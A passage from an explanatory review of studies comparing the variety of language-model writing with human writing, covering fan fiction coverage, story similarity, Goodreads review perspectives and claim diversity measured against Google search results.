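| Fan fiction | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.26 |

The models' coverage fell much more than people's on unusual texts. The comparison with people is needed because unusual texts are harder for anyone to match, so a drop in the models' coverage alone would prove little. On the word lists, the best model had 75% of the human sample's coverage overall and 24% at the periphery.

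When Yang and colleagues increased both the human and the model sample tenfold, the best model's coverage of peripheral texts rose more slowly than people's on all three tasks. For fan fiction, the model's coverage dropped from 61% to 41% of the human figure.

Pooling different models increased coverage little, because they mostly covered the same human texts. With the total number of texts held fixed, a mixture of all five models at both temperatures had a coverage of 0.56 on the rope task, while the best single model had 0.62. The mixture was slightly worse than the best model on fan fiction and slightly better on word lists. Even when every text from every model was kept, ten times as many as in the human sample, the pool had only 79% to 89% of the human sample's coverage.

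### Unusual writing is not the same as dissent

For fan fiction, Yang and colleagues compared the 1,085 human stories that Qwen2.5 7B reached with the 915 it missed. A character from the Harry Potter books appeared in 89% of the stories it reached and 60% of those it missed. Characters from outside the Harry Potter world appeared in 10% of the reached stories and 19% of the missed ones. The missed stories also had more sentences that were fragments, as a share of all their sentences.

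Some of this difference may come from the instructions. The models received a one-line request for a story, while the human writers chose their own subjects and wrote for a community with its own conventions. The second human sample came from the same website and so shared those conventions, which gave it an advantage unrelated to variety. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from the models' own limitations.

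A nearby text may also have little in common with the human one. Two people and two LLM judges examined pairs of human and model texts without knowing which was which. They found a clearly similar use in 77% of the rope pairs that counted as covered, compared with 23% of the others. For stories, coverage mostly reflects broad resemblance, since they found a clearly similar theme in 52% of the covered fan fiction pairs but a clearly similar event in only 32%.

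Peripheral texts also don't necessarily express minority opinions. A story made of sentence fragments can be unusual without expressing dissent, and a dissenting opinion can use ordinary words. An embedding model may place "Expand the car-free streets" close to "Do not expand the car-free streets", since they differ by only two words. Yang and colleagues caution that their ranking doesn't measure how common a text is in society.

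### Do stronger models write more varied texts?

The five models are small and date from 2024 and early 2025, but tests of stronger models gave results in the same direction. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal and Hatzel (2026) used 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, so people and models responded to the same requests. To reduce copying, they chose human stories posted within 15 minutes of each other. For each reference story, an automatic method picked which of two other stories on the same prompt was more similar in themes, events and outcomes.

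When one of the two candidates came from the same model as the reference, the method picked it 80% to 90% of the time for most models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. When the reference and one candidate were both by people, it picked the human candidate only 31% of the time. So a person's story was usually closer to a model's story than to another person's, which is what we would expect if models write near the centre of the human range. Showing the models all the earlier stories and asking for something as different as possible barely changed the results.

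Simple averages of embedding similarity are harder to interpret. Infinity-Chat, a benchmark that compares different models' answers to the same open-ended requests, had no human baseline for its similarity figures. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas still passed Infinity-Chat's similarity threshold because they responded to the same prompt. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) provides a human baseline for 23 open models in 13 languages. The average similarity was 0.75 between different models and 0.66 between different people. But the data can't show which human answers the models miss, because there are only about three human answers per prompt.

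### Perspectives in book reviews

Book reviews contain opinions, so they bear more directly on dissent. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) split 1,500 Goodreads reviews of each book into 1,000 reference reviews and 500 held-out ones. They embedded every sentence and clustered similar sentences into "aspects", such as remarks on how long the author takes to write a book. They then counted how many of each review's sentences belonged to each aspect and used these counts to sort the reviews into five groups, called perspectives. OvertonBench and PluralEval also cluster opinions, but in this paper a perspective is a combination of points that tend to occur together.

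Five small models reviewed the same books, either with a plain prompt or as a different persona each time. Coverage is the percentage of aspects or perspectives in the human reviews that appear at least once in the model reviews. The Jensen-Shannon figures compare how often each aspect appears, so they also reflect aspects that the models mention too rarely.

| Model | Aspect coverage, plain → personas | Jensen-Shannon, aspects | Perspective coverage, plain → personas |
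|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41% → 66% | 0.33 → 0.26 | 36% → 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 72% → 98% | 0.22 → 0.12 | 29% → 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% → 92% | 0.25 → 0.17 | 32% → 38% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59% → 69% | 0.27 → 0.24 | 38% → 44% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 73% → 76% | 0.23 → 0.23 | 43% → 40% |

The held-out human reviews covered 98% of the perspectives. Majer and colleagues call the diversity that Gemini showed with personas "merely performative". Its reviews mentioned nearly everything that people mention, but combined these points so similarly that they fell into fewer than two of the five groups on average.

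The perspective result has weaknesses. The groups depend on sentence counts, so a long review and a short one could end up in different groups even if they express the same opinion, and models may do badly partly because their reviews are similar in length. The paper's check on its clusters covers only aspects. In that check, an LLM judge could usually pick out a sentence that didn't belong, but the errors included a cluster about lists of must-read books that mixed praise with doubts about whether the book deserved to be on them.

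As with car-free streets, the distance alone would not have shown that groups were missing. The squared Jensen-Shannon distance for perspectives was only 0.06 to 0.09, presumably because most human reviews belong to one or two large groups and the other groups contain few.

Star ratings show the loss of disagreement more directly. People gave the books an average of 3.52 stars with a standard deviation of 1.30. GPT-4.1 mini's plain reviews averaged 4.07 with a standard deviation of 0.57. Adding personas lowered the average to 3.48, close to the human average, but raised the standard deviation only to 0.70.

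### Web search in place of a human sample

In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), a study led from the University of Copenhagen, Wright, Masud and colleagues compared models with web pages instead of a sample of people. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using 200 prompts per topic. A language model split the answers into 70 million claims, and a program grouped claims that imply each other. The baseline was the first 40 Google results for each topic.

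Wright and colleagues measured diversity as the effective number of different claims, calculated as the exponential of entropy. Comparing samples of equal size would favour repetitive sources, because a sample can capture everything in a repetitive source but miss most of a varied one. They therefore used the number of claims that appeared only once or twice to estimate how complete each sample was, then reduced the more complete samples until all were equally complete.

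Search results had an effective number of 3,110 claims per topic, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. Search was therefore 18.7% more varied than GPT-5 or, equivalently, GPT-5 was about 16% less varied than search. *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), the University of Copenhagen's public announcement of the study, reverses the comparison by giving the figure as "at least 18.7 per cent less varied". The true gap may be larger than either figure, because the search samples were often less complete than the models'.

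Most models were much further behind. In a statistical model of all the results, a typical language model working from memory had an effective number of about 940 claims, and one given extracts from search results had about 1,600. Newer models were generally more varied than older ones, which is evidence against the idea that models are steadily becoming more uniform.

Larger models were less varied than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorize more and so repeat the same material. Small models may also score as more varied because they make more mistakes, since every false claim adds to the count. The measure has no equivalent of the in-boundary rate to detect this, and Wright and colleagues agree that diversity should be considered alongside accuracy and relevance.

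Web pages also aren't a sample of a human population, because Google selects and ranks them and some may contain text written by models. The study has no second set of pages to show how much the baseline varies. It pools answers to 200 prompts, while a user may ask only once.

Wright and colleagues came closer to examining whose knowledge is missing by comparing the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. For topics from five of eight countries, the claims reflected the English articles significantly more than the local ones, and no country showed the reverse. All the prompts were in English, so the result doesn't show what the models would write for someone who asks in the local language.
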